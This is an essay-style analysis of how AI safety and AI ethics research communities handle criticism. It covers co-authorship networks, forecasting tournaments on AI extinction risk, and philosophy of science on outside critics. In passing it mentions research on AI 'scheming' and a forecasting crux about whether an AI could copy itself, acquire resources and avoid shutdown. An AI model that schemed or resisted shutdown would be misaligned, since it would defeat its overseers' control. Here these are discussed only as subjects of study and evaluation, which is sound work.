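Roytburg and Miller measured the divide by looking at who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and searched them for 114 safety keywords, such as "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "hate speech". They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

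They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. They report that 83.1 per cent of the links joined people on the same side. If people had chosen co-authors regardless of side, the figure would have been about half.

Researchers probably prefer their own side less than this suggests, because the labelling method creates some of the apparent preference. A joint paper counts towards both coauthors' labels, so coauthors tend to get the same label. Someone with only safety keywords can't have written a paper with someone who has only ethics keywords, since any keyword in the joint paper would count for both. Every link between the two sides must therefore involve someone who has published on both subjects.

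In the network, 51 per cent of authors had papers with both safety and ethics keywords, 27 per cent had only safety keywords, and 22 per cent had only ethics keywords. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between people who focus exclusively on one side. But their percentages are exactly consistent with a network of only two kinds of author, so they seem to have assigned everyone who works on both to one side or the other.

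Roytburg and Miller also shuffled the labels at random among the authors, and the real network was far more divided than the shuffled ones. But a shared paper helps determine the labels of everyone who wrote it, and shuffling removes that link. The real network would therefore look more divided even if researchers ignored field when choosing co-authors. A fairer test would label two co-authors using only the papers they wrote without each other.

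The study's second main finding is that a few people provide most of the connections between the safety and ethics communities. According to the abstract, 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of these connections, but the detailed results are for authors rather than papers. The 5 per cent of authors with the most co-authors, about 230 people, lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors that connect someone in safety to someone in ethics.

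When the labels are shuffled, however, the same share of authors lies on 86.4 per cent of the chains. A few well-connected authors would dominate this network no matter how it was divided. Removing the best-connected authors also breaks these connections at nearly the same rate in the real and shuffled networks, so the apparent fragility is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

Another result suggests a real but modest gap between safety and ethics researchers. A random safety author and a random ethics author are connected within five co-authorship steps 16.9 per cent of the time, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. But two random ethics authors are connected that closely only 15.0 per cent of the time, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.

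Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints, which are papers posted online before or instead of formal review, partly because many would duplicate conference papers. Safety researchers publish many of their ideas as preprints, company reports and forum posts, so the data leave out a lot of their work. Including it could make the gap look wider if its authors rarely work with ethics researchers, or narrower if joint projects often appear in these forms first.

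Even a complete map of co-authors would not show whether the communities correct each other, because people seldom write papers with those they criticise. An ethics researcher could publish a reply that exposes a serious error in a safety paper and changes the field, without adding a link to the network. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social separation and not the exchange of ideas. Measuring correction would require tracing particular criticisms from one community and checking whether researchers in the other answered them or changed what they did.

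### The charge that AI safety is too uniform

A community might also correct itself if its members differ enough to notice each other's mistakes. Critics of AI safety doubt that people in the field do. Much of the criticism concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and supplies a large share of the field's money and people.

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher involved in effective altruism since 2015, argued in 2020 that the movement relied too heavily on "value-aligned" people. Organisations hire and fund people who share their goals and assumptions because working with them is quicker, and those recruits then choose the next ones. Members welcome minor disagreements, which make everyone feel open-minded, but anyone who questions a basic assumption risks looking as if they haven't understood it. Cremer thought the movement's admiration for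 intelligence made this worse, because people were afraid to seem slow.

*What actually is “value-alignment”?*, a later post on the movement's forum, complains that in practice the term usually means accepting a whole package of philosophical, political and methodological views, not just being committed to doing good.

Cremer's mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it was mostly personal experience, as Cremer acknowledged. Cremer also cited a 2019 survey in which 81 per cent of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that only the results of our actions matter morally. In another survey, 23 per cent of philosophers did. But a movement devoted to getting the best results will naturally attract consequentialists, and they can still disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

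*We are incredibly homogenous*, another forum post, claims that diverse communities are typically much better at analysing the world and solving problems. The hundreds of team studies described earlier don't support that, since they found almost no average link between diversity and performance. *Intellectual Diversity in AI Safety* makes a narrower and stronger argument that if everyone in a field starts from the same few books, they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

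The post gives an example of such a mistake. According to the researcher Ben Garfinkel, the classic arguments for a sudden leap in AI confused a leap to human-level AI with a leap from there to superintelligence. In his view, they exaggerated the danger by assuming the first while arguing for the second. Many people had read these arguments before Garfinkel separated the two leaps.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes more recent signs of the problem. Researchers, funders and company staff often live in the same few cities, and many are friends or partners. Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to powerful AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

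Many safety researchers also bypass formal peer review because it takes months. As a result, fewer strangers check their work. Some language researchers complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models don't engage with the established field and keep reinventing its methods. This wastes effort, and it is also a failure of correction, because somebody in the established field already knew the answer.

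Transformer also quotes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims. The paper compares research on scheming to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into what the animals did. It warns that most papers on scheming were written by a small, tight-knit group of people who already expect dangerous AI and may be too ready to see scheming. The critics who wrote it take the risk seriously themselves. Their warning is evidence of groupthink in the field, but also evidence that some people in or near the field are willing to point it out.

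### Replies from inside the field

A researcher who replied to *Intellectual Diversity in AI Safety* had started working on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's influential book. The researcher knew about Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but disliked its approach, and a background in numerical algorithms had given them different intuitions, especially about systems that make small errors. They still thought most of the classic arguments needed only modest repairs. Because they reached a similar conclusion by a different route, their agreement is better support for it than agreement from someone who started with the book, although they had also learned a great deal from others in the field.

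The critic answered that such people seemed rare. Another commenter replied that many leading researchers, including Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano, accepted only parts of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky said.

The best evidence of disagreement comes from *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which reports interviews conducted with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Seven broadly accepted the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or the gradual collapse of human institutions. Each count includes only the experts who raised that point, so the rest didn't necessarily disagree.

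The experts also criticised their own field when asked about its mistakes. Nine thought it had relied too much on abstract theory, eight called it too insular, and four said that too many people deferred to a few leaders. They disagreed on the remedies. Four thought some campaigners sounded too extreme, but David Krueger, an AI professor, thought the field was too timid about saying that AI might take over.

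Evan Hubinger defended the early theoretical work, saying there had been no capable models to experiment on. By the time of the interviews, he thought the best research was all empirical. The field did move in the direction its critics wanted, but this may have been due more to better models than to the criticism.

These disagreements weaken the claim that everyone in AI safety thinks alike. They don't rule out a shared blind spot, because people can argue about how AI will take over without asking whether it could. Everyone interviewed already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the sample also lacked some of the most pessimistic people, whom several interviewees criticised.

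Close-knit groups have advantages too. *aog's Shortform* describes the field as several "scenes", each with its own assumptions. One includes MIRI and campaigners who want to stop or pause AI development, and another includes Anthropic and organisations that work on practical safety techniques. aog argues that people in a scene can develop ideas that would seem strange to outsiders. A new idea may need a few years among sympathetic colleagues before it can survive a hostile review. If the scenes differ enough, they can then criticise each other, but they will still miss any assumption they all share.

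### A tournament of persuasion

For its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people who disagreed about the risks and paid them to change each other's minds. About half were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, biological threats or existential risk in general. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away. The institute's summaries differ on which group had 89 members and which had 80.

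From June to October, the participants predicted outcomes ranging from AI test scores to human extinction. They worked first alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in teams that mixed the two. Finally, each team read another team's arguments. The institute offered prizes for persuasive explanations. Because it could not reward a correct prediction of extinction after the fact, it also rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

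*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. A catastrophe was defined as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups differed most on AI. Experts on AI put the risk of extinction from it at 3 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent.

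Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of argument hardly narrowed these gaps. They point out that this would be puzzling if everyone had weighed the evidence methodically, since each side had learned that many well-informed people disagreed with it. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. As support, they found that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried the others were.

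Participants gave more mundane explanations. One who commented on the announcement recalled waiting more than a week for most feedback and having forgotten the argument by then. This person had about a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous usernames, and formed no real connection with them. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complex topics and had wanted to set up calls instead. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

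Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes a longer account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI. McCluskey thought the discussion became nearly useless after a couple of weeks, partly because it was spread over 59 questions. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely. The main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey weakened this objection by pointing the person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who had developed a mathematics of causation. Most of the tournament gave people little chance to find specific objections like this one, which a relevant source could address.

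New evidence didn't change many minds either. The institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their forecasts. The superforecasters' doubts were mainly about what would happen after human-level AI arrived, so better chatbots couldn't settle the disagreement. When asked to assume that such AI would exist by 2070, they still put the chance of extinction at only about 1 per cent.

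The experts may also have been less independent of each other than one would assume from their number. About 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Their greater concern could reflect deeper knowledge, but some of it could arise because they read the same books and took part in the same conversations, or because people who worry about extinction are more likely to study it.

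### Who was right about the near future

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

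The two groups made the same large error about AI. The table shows the probability they gave to the progress that occurred on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
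| The score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters, but both groups gave each result less than an even chance. All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in AI models, so they don't count as four independent forecasting failures. Events with a 25 per cent chance happen a quarter of the time, so the experts' forecasts were not absurd, but the forecast of 2.3 per cent is harder to excuse.

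The experts forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters but did worse on green technology, so their advantage on AI is weak evidence that they understood technology better. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. One possible explanation for both results is that experts tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which would have made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about carbon capture.

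Overall, taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because one person's excessive optimism offset another's excessive pessimism. But combining forecasts couldn't remove an error that both groups shared, as with the three raters who all scored a reply too high. Any weighted average of the two groups' forecasts for the Olympiad would lie between 2.3 and 8.6 per cent.

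The wording of a question can also create a shared error. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but the tournament didn't test this. If the format pushed both groups in the same direction, comparing their estimates wouldn't reveal the error.

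The near-term results also can't settle who was right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the 38 questions and how much long-term risk they saw. Its fuller report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, describes the two groups' performance as "parity". The next large set of answers will come in 2030. One question is whether Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

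### Searching for what would change people's minds

The institute then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle the matter. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

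The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts, instead of covering dozens of topics. A useful crux had to have an answer by 2030 and a reasonable chance of bringing the two groups closer. Suppose a "yes" has a one-in-ten chance and would close the gap by ten percentage points, while a "no" would change nothing. On average, the answer would close the gap by one point.

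One of the best cruxes they found was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close about 5 per cent of their disagreement, or one point of a twenty-point gap. If their estimates are right, even an excellent piece of evidence by 2030 will leave most of the disagreement in place.

Neither group substantially changed its forecast during the project, but the discussion clarified what they disagreed about. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics a 30 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. So two groups that seemed to disagree by a factor of more than 150 had fairly similar views about whether AI might eventually go badly wrong. Much of their disagreement was about how soon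 this might happen and whether the harm would amount to an existential catastrophe.

That is useful to evaluators, who can debate which dangerous abilities to test for in the next few years without first agreeing on the chance of extinction. But the result comes from only 22 people, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed. People with less settled opinions might have changed their views more.

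In its later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute regularly asks several hundred experts for new forecasts and compares them with those of superforecasters and the public, without trying to make anyone agree. In the first results, from November 2025, experts and superforecasters differed on few questions, and where they did, the experts usually expected faster progress. The experts expected less progress than the heads of leading AI companies and more than the public did. Computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists did not differ systematically from one another.

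This agreement between professions could come from good evidence they all share, or from a shared mistake like the one in 2022, when experts and superforecasters both wrongly thought the coming AI results were unlikely. LEAP's main advantage is that it surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show who changes their mind after a surprise and whether their next forecasts are better.

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will transform society slowly, as electricity did, because institutions take decades to adapt. In 2025, after debating in public, writers from both sides published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* about the views they shared.

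The two sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that an AI with such abilities would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody yet knew how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Both wanted companies to be more open about their systems and governments to get better at tracking AI's progress, and both opposed handing control of critical systems to AI. Neither side gave up its forecast, and they still disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive and how quickly it would change the world.

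## What makes criticism from outsiders worth having and likely to be heard

Philosophers have long argued that communities need criticism from outsiders, meaning people who don't belong to the organisation or expert community they criticise. Such criticism can still seem like wasted effort, since months of argument between experts and superforecasters changed few minds about AI.

### The argument for outside critics

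In the chapter "Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion" of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill observed that people who doubt their own judgment tend to trust the beliefs of those around them. Mill noted that who those people are is a matter of chance, and that the causes that make someone a churchman in London would have made them a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. His remedy was open argument, because an unpopular opinion may be true or partly true. He also wrote that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," so even a false opinion helps by making people work out why they reject it.

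The American philosopher Helen Longino developed a similar argument about science in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). Data support a conclusion only together with background assumptions, which scientists often don't notice they are making. In one of her examples, anthropologists who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution saw chipped stones from early human sites as hunting tools, while those who credited women's gathering saw them as tools for preparing plants. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* explains Longino's conclusion that a mixed community is better able to recognise and question its assumptions.

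The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Members of a community share assumptions.
- Those assumptions affect what they accept as evidence.
- People who don't share the assumptions can notice them.
- So the community needs critics who don't share them.

Communities vary in how much their members have in common. Most of the red-teaming researchers Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had the same basic picture of their task, but the AI safety experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* disagreed even about whether the standard story of an AI takeover was right. A critic who expects everyone in a field to think alike may attack a view that few of them hold.

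There is good evidence that people's assumptions affect how they treat evidence. In the immigration study described earlier, teams with opposite opinions drew opposite conclusions from the same data. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) gives a historical example. In 1714 Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the entries, insisted that only astronomy could provide one, but the practical solution was a clock built by John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker. Still, people can't dismiss every result that contradicts their assumptions. Forecasters who had thought AI very unlikely to win an Olympiad gold medal had to accept it when it happened.

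The third premise is true only in a weak sense. Outsiders can notice a hidden assumption, but they often don't, and they bring assumptions of their own. Every reader of the heart study described earlier missed the same impossible score, although none of them had written the paper. Insiders also sometimes find their own community's mistakes, as Ben Garfinkel did with the classic arguments about a sudden leap in AI.

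Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Outside critics must also be right often enough to justify the time spent answering them, and insiders must be unable to find the same errors with less effort. A safer conclusion is that a community's agreement is weaker evidence that its beliefs are true if nobody with different assumptions has examined them.

### Four conditions for useful criticism

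Longino argued that having critics isn't enough, because a community can ignore them. She set out four conditions that allow criticism to change what a community believes. Rolin (2021) lists them as public venues, uptake, shared standards, and tempered equality of intellectual authority.

Critics need public venues, such as journals and conferences. The tobacco company Philip Morris denied one to its own scientists. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a psychologist at the company, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company made him withdraw a paper that a journal had accepted, and closed his laboratory in 1984.

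Uptake means that the community responds to criticism. Lee and Schunn say members may respond with new data, reasons or arguments, or by changing their beliefs, so a good defence counts too. Psychologists failed to respond in this way for decades. In 1962 Jacob Cohen showed that typical studies in a leading journal had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Psychologists read and cited the paper, but when Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer checked the journal's successor in 1989, they found no improvement.

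Shared standards give the critic and the community something to appeal to when they disagree. The Catholic Church invited the atheist writer Christopher Hitchens to argue against making Mother Teresa a saint. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, one of his complaints was that she wanted to convert people to Catholicism. The Church listened but decided his argument was irrelevant. No fact about her conversions could have settled the disagreement, because he saw them as a fault and the Church did not.

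Equality of intellectual authority means that arguments should prevail because they are good, not because powerful people support them. The standard example of its failure is Soviet biology, where Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, announced in 1948 that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Many geneticists then lost their jobs. Longino called the equality "tempered" because people who know more about a question may still deserve more attention.

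It is hard to say how far to temper openness to outside criticism. In *Inclusion and Objectivity*, Levisohn (2001) tests Longino's theory on the few researchers who denied that HIV causes AIDS. They were outside the mainstream and questioned its basic assumptions, as the theory recommends. They also won the sympathy of South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that his government's delay in providing treatment caused more than 330,000 deaths.

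A defender of Longino can reply that the community had answered the dissenters by standards they claimed to share, and so could stop giving them equal attention. But the majority decides when a critic has lost the argument, and the critic may be challenging the assumptions behind that decision. Longino's conditions don't remove this difficulty, but they do let observers check, for example, whether anyone answered the objection with evidence or merely pointed out that the critic was in a minority.

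### Are people at the margins better critics?

*Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity* (Freedman, 2009) summarises Longino's view that diversity among investigators makes science objective. On this view, any critic whose assumptions differ may be useful. Standpoint theory, which Fazelpour and Fleisher apply to AI raters, makes the stronger claim that people pushed to the margins of a society can come to understand parts of it better than the people at its centre.

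The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins gave the example of Black women who worked as servants in White American homes. They saw the families' private lives up close but knew they would never belong, so they could recognise beliefs the families took for granted. Their employers had much less need to understand the servants' lives.

One objection to the theory is that exclusion also deprives people of education, data and time. Another is that people can be marginal in one way and privileged in another, and members of one marginal group often disagree, so we can't use the theory to decide whom to believe. A third is that we can't show that a group sees something more accurately without some way of checking what is true. If we have one, we can use it to check the criticism itself, and the critic's social position no longer matters.

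The best reply is that we can use people's social position to decide where to look for criticism, even if we can't use it to judge whether the criticism is correct. This weaker claim fits the evidence from AI evaluation, where members of groups targeted by hate speech judged it somewhat differently from other people but were no better at getting AI systems to produce it. The claim also applies better to questions about how institutions treat people than to questions about whether a program has a memory error.

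### Outsiders who don't know enough

The philosopher Ballantyne (2019) uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for judging questions outside one's expertise. Both experts and novices do this. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, give the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who promoted the health benefits of vitamin C although medical experts denied them. Experts may be especially likely to make this mistake, because success in one field gives them unearned confidence in another.

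Many important questions don't belong to a single field. Ballantyne calls them hybridised questions, and *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* gives the example of moving America's electricity grids to renewable energy, which requires engineers, climatologists and others. Each of them would be trespassing on the others' fields if they answered alone, but they could answer responsibly together. Whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about child custody is a similar question. A divorce lawyer who says that the advice would make a parent lose the case is speaking within her expertise, even if she has never studied AI. She would be trespassing if she went on to explain how to retrain the model.

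*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne doesn't consider whether trespassing might have systematic benefits, and asks who gave each group of experts its territory. This is a fair complaint, because a rule that kept all outsiders away would also protect a field's mistakes. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think that outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that outsiders should also know whom to defer to and take the existing debate very seriously.

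Weak criticism also takes up time even when nobody believes it, because somebody has to read it. Jeppesen and Lakhani studied contests in which firms invited anyone to solve their scientific problems. The firms received about 1,640 answers and rewarded 75, or one in 22. If each answer took an hour to read, they would have spent 22 hours reading for every answer they rewarded. That is little time to spend on a problem that a laboratory has failed to solve for years, but a lot for a complaint that a member of staff could easily have raised.

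### Why a community shouldn't agree too quickly

A community that responded to every criticism would abandon good ideas too soon. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer examined more than a thousand stomach biopsies without finding bacteria, and most researchers lost interest in the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. He had used a stain that shows the bacteria poorly. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea and turned out to be right.

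Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used a computer simulation to study how a research community can settle on the worse of two methods. Each researcher chooses between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Those who think the new method is probably better try it and tell their contacts the results, and everyone who hears adjusts their beliefs. Those who think it is worse stay with the old method, so their work produces no evidence about the new one. If everyone gives up on the new method, nobody will discover that it was better.

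Suppose an old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients, and researchers know that a new one cures either 60 or 40 per cent. The true figure is 60. Six researchers each start with odds of 2 to 1 that the new treatment is better, and each tries it on ten patients. Every cure multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and every failure divides them by 1.5. A researcher who saw two more failures than cures, and no one else's results, would lower the odds to 0.89 to 1 and give up on the new treatment.

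If the six researchers don't share their results, each has about a 17 per cent chance of giving up after this round, but the chance that all six do is only about one in 47,000. If they share everything, they all make the same choice, and the chance that they all give up is about 4 per cent. Sharing therefore makes each researcher less likely to be misled, but makes it much more likely that they are all misled together. In a loosely connected group, those who continue can later win back those who gave up. Zollman found that such groups were more reliable in some circumstances but took longer to agree.

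Later work makes this result look much less general. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that limiting contact helps only when the problem is especially hard, for instance because the two options are nearly equal or the researchers have little data. In most other cases, limiting contact is bad advice, because with more data shared results are less likely to mislead everyone. In the ulcer-style example, if each of the six researchers treated 100 patients instead of ten, the chance of this happening would fall below one in a million.

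A community can also keep considering several ideas without cutting contact. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many methods of improving group decisions, including reluctance to change, work by preserving different solutions for a while. Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the same mechanisms can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. The HIV dissenters are an extreme example of that harm.

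An outsider may be useful simply because they haven't heard that an idea failed. If one red team tries an attack ten times without success and tells everyone, the others may decide not to try it. A newcomer who does could find that it works on the eleventh attempt. This is a good reason to let red teams search separately for a while, but not to stop them from ever sharing results.

### Solvers from distant fields

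Jeppesen and Lakhani provide some of the best-known evidence that outsiders can solve problems that insiders could not. They studied 166 problems that 26 firms posted on InnoCentive, a website with up to 80,000 registered solvers. The firms' own scientists had already tried to solve most of the problems, sometimes for years. Outsiders solved 49 of the 166, or 29.5 per cent.

To find out who won, Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted answers and analysed 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. Each person rated how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Those further away were more likely to win, by about 3.3 per cent for each step on the scale. The result is fragile, since it lost statistical significance when the researchers left out people who had worked in teams. The ratings were also self-reported, and winners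 may like to remember the problem as further from their field than it was.

Sixty-five per cent of these outsiders had doctorates. People with fewer scientific interests were, if anything, more likely to win. Nearly three-quarters of the winners based their answer at least partly on an existing solution, their own or someone else's. Outsiders may therefore often contribute by recognising that an unfamiliar problem resembles one their own field has already solved.

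The study is also famous for finding that women did better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute to women's exclusion from the scientific establishment. They estimate that being a woman raised the probability of winning by 23.4 per cent. But overall, a woman who opened a problem was about as likely to win it as a man was. Women made up 15.6 per cent of the people who opened a problem, 11.4 per cent of those who submitted an answer and 15.2 per cent of the winners. Among those who submitted, 8 per cent of women and 6 per cent of men won, a gap that chance could easily explain. The 23.4 per cent estimate comes from a survey with only seven winning women, after a statistical correction for who chose to submit. Women may simply have been more selective about submitting answers, as the researchers themselves suggest. The finding therefore gives standpoint theory little support.

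These contests also made it unusually easy for outsiders to be heard. The firms asked for help, stated in advance what a solution had to do, and judged answers without knowing who had sent them. A critic who tells a community that it has misunderstood its subject has none of these advantages.

### What happens when a star scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied fields where nobody had invited outsiders in. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used keywords and the words in titles and abstracts to define 3,076 small subfields around these scientists' recent papers, then compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

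After a star's death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Their work was often influential. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the most cited 1 per cent of all biomedical papers rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the less cited half hardly changed.

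The stars don't seem to have kept newcomers out deliberately. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award government grants, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. As evidence, they found that subfields that had lost one of the more highly cited stars grew by about 13 per cent, while the others grew by about 4 per cent. But newcomers may also have seen an opportunity in work the star would otherwise have done, and we can't determine their motives from publication records.

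Some fields stayed harder to enter than others even after the star had gone. Growth was about 22 per cent in subfields whose papers had been relatively varied and 7 per cent in those whose papers had been closely related. It also tended to be smaller where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels. These differences are only suggestive, because the fields also differed in other ways.

The newcomers mostly worked on the subfield's usual topics but drew on ideas from elsewhere, and they didn't generally overturn its accepted views. The study is therefore better evidence that fields can miss useful outside ideas than that their leaders were wrong. High citation counts show that other scientists used the work, but don't show that it was correct.

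### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

A group that struggles to find real critics could ask one of its members to act as one. Mill recommended inventing opponents if none existed, and giving them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could think of. The term "devil's advocate" comes from a Catholic official whose job, from 1587 to 1983, was to argue against each proposed saint.

Nemeth and her students compared a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter. People in groups of four discussed by computer, from behind partitions, how much money an injured person should receive, and everyone favoured a low sum. The messages each participant saw from the others were scripted, and in some groups one supposed member argued for a high sum. Participants believed either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had assigned it. Although the arguments were identical,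 participants who faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides more evenly, while those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more arguments for their original view.

In a second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned argument, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know either way. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, each participant listed as many solutions as possible. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. Even an advocate who believed the argument didn't have this effect, so the assignment itself seems to have weakened the challenge. Nemeth said in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice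 for Better Decision Making* that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* reports a 2002 experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tended to look for information that supported the option they already preferred. Members who really disagreed reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that a group can think of more solutions without choosing the right one. They cite two reviews that found that devil's advocates and similar techniques improve group decisions. A devil's advocate may therefore be better than no dissent, though worse than a real dissenter. In their hidden-profile experiment, described earlier, real disagreement helped mainly because groups discussed the facts more intensively, and it helped more when one of the dissenters was right.

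Red teaming is partly role-play, since testers attack a system because somebody asked them to. That matters less when they can demonstrate a flaw, because a successful attack works whatever the attacker believes. But some criticism can't be demonstrated, such as an objection to the company's whole idea of which harms are likely. A company would do better to seek such criticism from someone who sincerely believes it than to assign a colleague to argue it.

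### Being right and being heard

A critic can be right without being heard. Harrison's clock met a standard that Parliament had published in advance, but he still had to fight the judges for years and didn't get the last of his money until 1773, when he was 80. The HIV dissenters were wrong, but a president listened to them.

Critics are more likely to be right if they know a relevant subject well, even if it isn't the field they criticise. They also need to spend time on the problem. InnoCentive's winners spent an average of 112 hours on their answers, and the losers 33. Coming from a distant field may help, but the evidence for this is weaker than its reputation, and none of these studies shows an advantage for outsiders who know little about anything relevant.

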